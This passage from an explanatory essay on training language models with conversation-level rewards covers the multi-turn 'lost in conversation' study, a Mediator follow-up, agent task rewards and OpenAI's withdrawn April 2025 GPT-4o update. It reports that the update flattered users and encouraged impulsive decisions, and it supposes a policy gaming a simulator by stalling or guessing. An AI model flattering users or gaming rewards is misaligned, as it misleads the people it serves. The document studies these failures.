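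These comparisons tested preference-trained models against GPT-3 and imitation-trained models, but not against any model trained on complete conversations. They show that learning from preferences worked much better than not doing so, but not how much better a model might have become if raters had spent some of their time judging how conversations ended.

### Lost in conversation

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how language models' performance changed when a task unfolded over several turns. They took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces. One instruction was to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asked how long it would be before Jay was ready for a snowball fight, then gave at most one more fact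 per turn.

The instructions covered programming, database queries, commands to other software, arithmetic, captions for tables and summaries of documents. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each of three forms, which came to more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Every task already had a measure of success, so programs could score the results.

On average, models lost 39% of their single-message score when the same information arrived in pieces. The paper also gives a loss of 35% and a fall from 90% to 65%, but its table of results supports 39%. GPT-4.1's score dropped from 96.6 to 72.6 on programming and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. Models kept 95% of their score when they received all the pieces as a list in one message, so the wording of the pieces did not cause the drop.

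Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues compared each model's best runs on an instruction (the 90th percentile) with its worst (the 10th). The best runs scored only 16% lower than with a single message, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Having the models choose their most probable words hardly helped. Two reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, did no better than the others.

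The researchers traced the trouble to early guesses: models often proposed complete solutions too soon, then built on them when new facts arrived. For example, "three hours" is a sensible answer until Jay's user mentions melting, which changes it to five. The models also paid too much attention to the first and last turns, and wrote long replies full of assumptions that they could later confuse with the user's requirements.

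Repeating the information recovered part of the loss. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the information arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| All earlier pieces repeated at every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

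For GPT-4o, a final reminder recovered about half of the lost performance. The model then had the same facts as in the single message, so the remaining gap probably came from the conversation before the reminder, including the model's own wrong answers. A reminder at the end is also unrealistic, because it isn't known in advance which of a person's messages will be the last.

The simulated user was easier to deal with than a person in some ways. It always supplied everything the model needed and never wandered off the subject. The conversation also ended as soon as one answer was correct, so a model could have several attempts. Laban and colleagues therefore think they underestimated the loss in real use. But unlike many people, their simulated user never objected to a wrong assumption.

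*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) makes this criticism, calling the simulated users "lazy". It attributes the failures mainly to a mismatch between what a user means and what the model infers, rather than to a lack of ability. It proposes a separate component, the Mediator, which rewrites the user's input to make the real goal explicit before the assistant responds. With the Mediator, several kinds of models recovered much of their lost performance. Laban and colleagues had wanted developers to train models to be reliable over many turns without such help.

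Training on judgements of single replies could be a cause under either explanation, because it does not directly penalize guesses that lead to errors later in the conversation. Neither experiment tests this, which would require comparing two models that differed only in whether their training rewards covered one reply or the whole conversation. The fifteen models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the loss may not apply to newer models.

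### Rewards for finished tasks

Laban and colleagues built their simulation to test models, but it could also be used to train one on a return, because it has a user with a goal, a complete conversation and a score for the result. Training on it unchanged would repeat the old problem of policies learning a simulator's habits. The simulation has no penalty for extra turns or wrong answers, so a policy could succeed by asking "Anything else?" until the simulated user had revealed every fact, or by guessing at every turn. Real people wouldn't tolerate either for long, so the reward would again need penalties for turns and wrong answers, as in the telephone systems.

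Tasks are simpler to train on when they don't involve a user's later turns. When a developer trains a language model as an agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, the whole task can be one episode. For example, an agent fixing a fault in a program reads files, changes some of them and runs tests, and the reward can depend on whether the tests pass at the end. That reward then also counts toward the agent's early choices, as the return does in dialogue. The computer's responses replace the caller's, and the developer can sample as many of them as the budget allows.

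NJFun's reward also depended on a checkable result, and its callers' ratings did not improve when they completed more tasks. Similarly, a program could pass its tests and still leave its owner dissatisfied because she can't understand the changes or because the tests didn't cover what she cared about. Requests such as career advice have no test, so the developer still has to rely on someone's judgement.

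### Thumbs as a reward

In April 2025, OpenAI used judgements from real users as a reward in training an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained such updates. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The signals covered correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users liked the replies, and agreement with the company's written rules for the model's behaviour. This method still trains on single replies, but it combines several rewards, and the developer chooses their weights.

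OpenAI's April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under replies. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the thumbs ratings were one of several changes that had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback can favour agreeable replies, so the ratings probably added to the effect. The company had also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and newer data, and it didn't publish separate tests of the changes. Its account is therefore good evidence that the changes went wrong in combination, but weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed.

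The checks before release had the same weakness as the reward. In small user trials, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the results were good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and it put the positive user results ahead of the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. The testers had spent time interacting with the model, so they could notice a manner that might seem friendly in a single reply.

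Like the ratings in the telephone studies, and unlike those used for InstructGPT, the thumbs came from the person who made the request, but they did not cover the whole conversation. They also came only from users who chose to press a button, which is a version of the missing-questionnaire problem. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead, but did not say how it would measure that.

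A questionnaire at the end of each conversation might have come too early. A user pleased that the model endorsed a reckless plan would probably rate the conversation highly, like a caller who hangs up satisfied because she doesn't know she was given the time of the wrong train. The user could judge the conversation better after acting on the advice.
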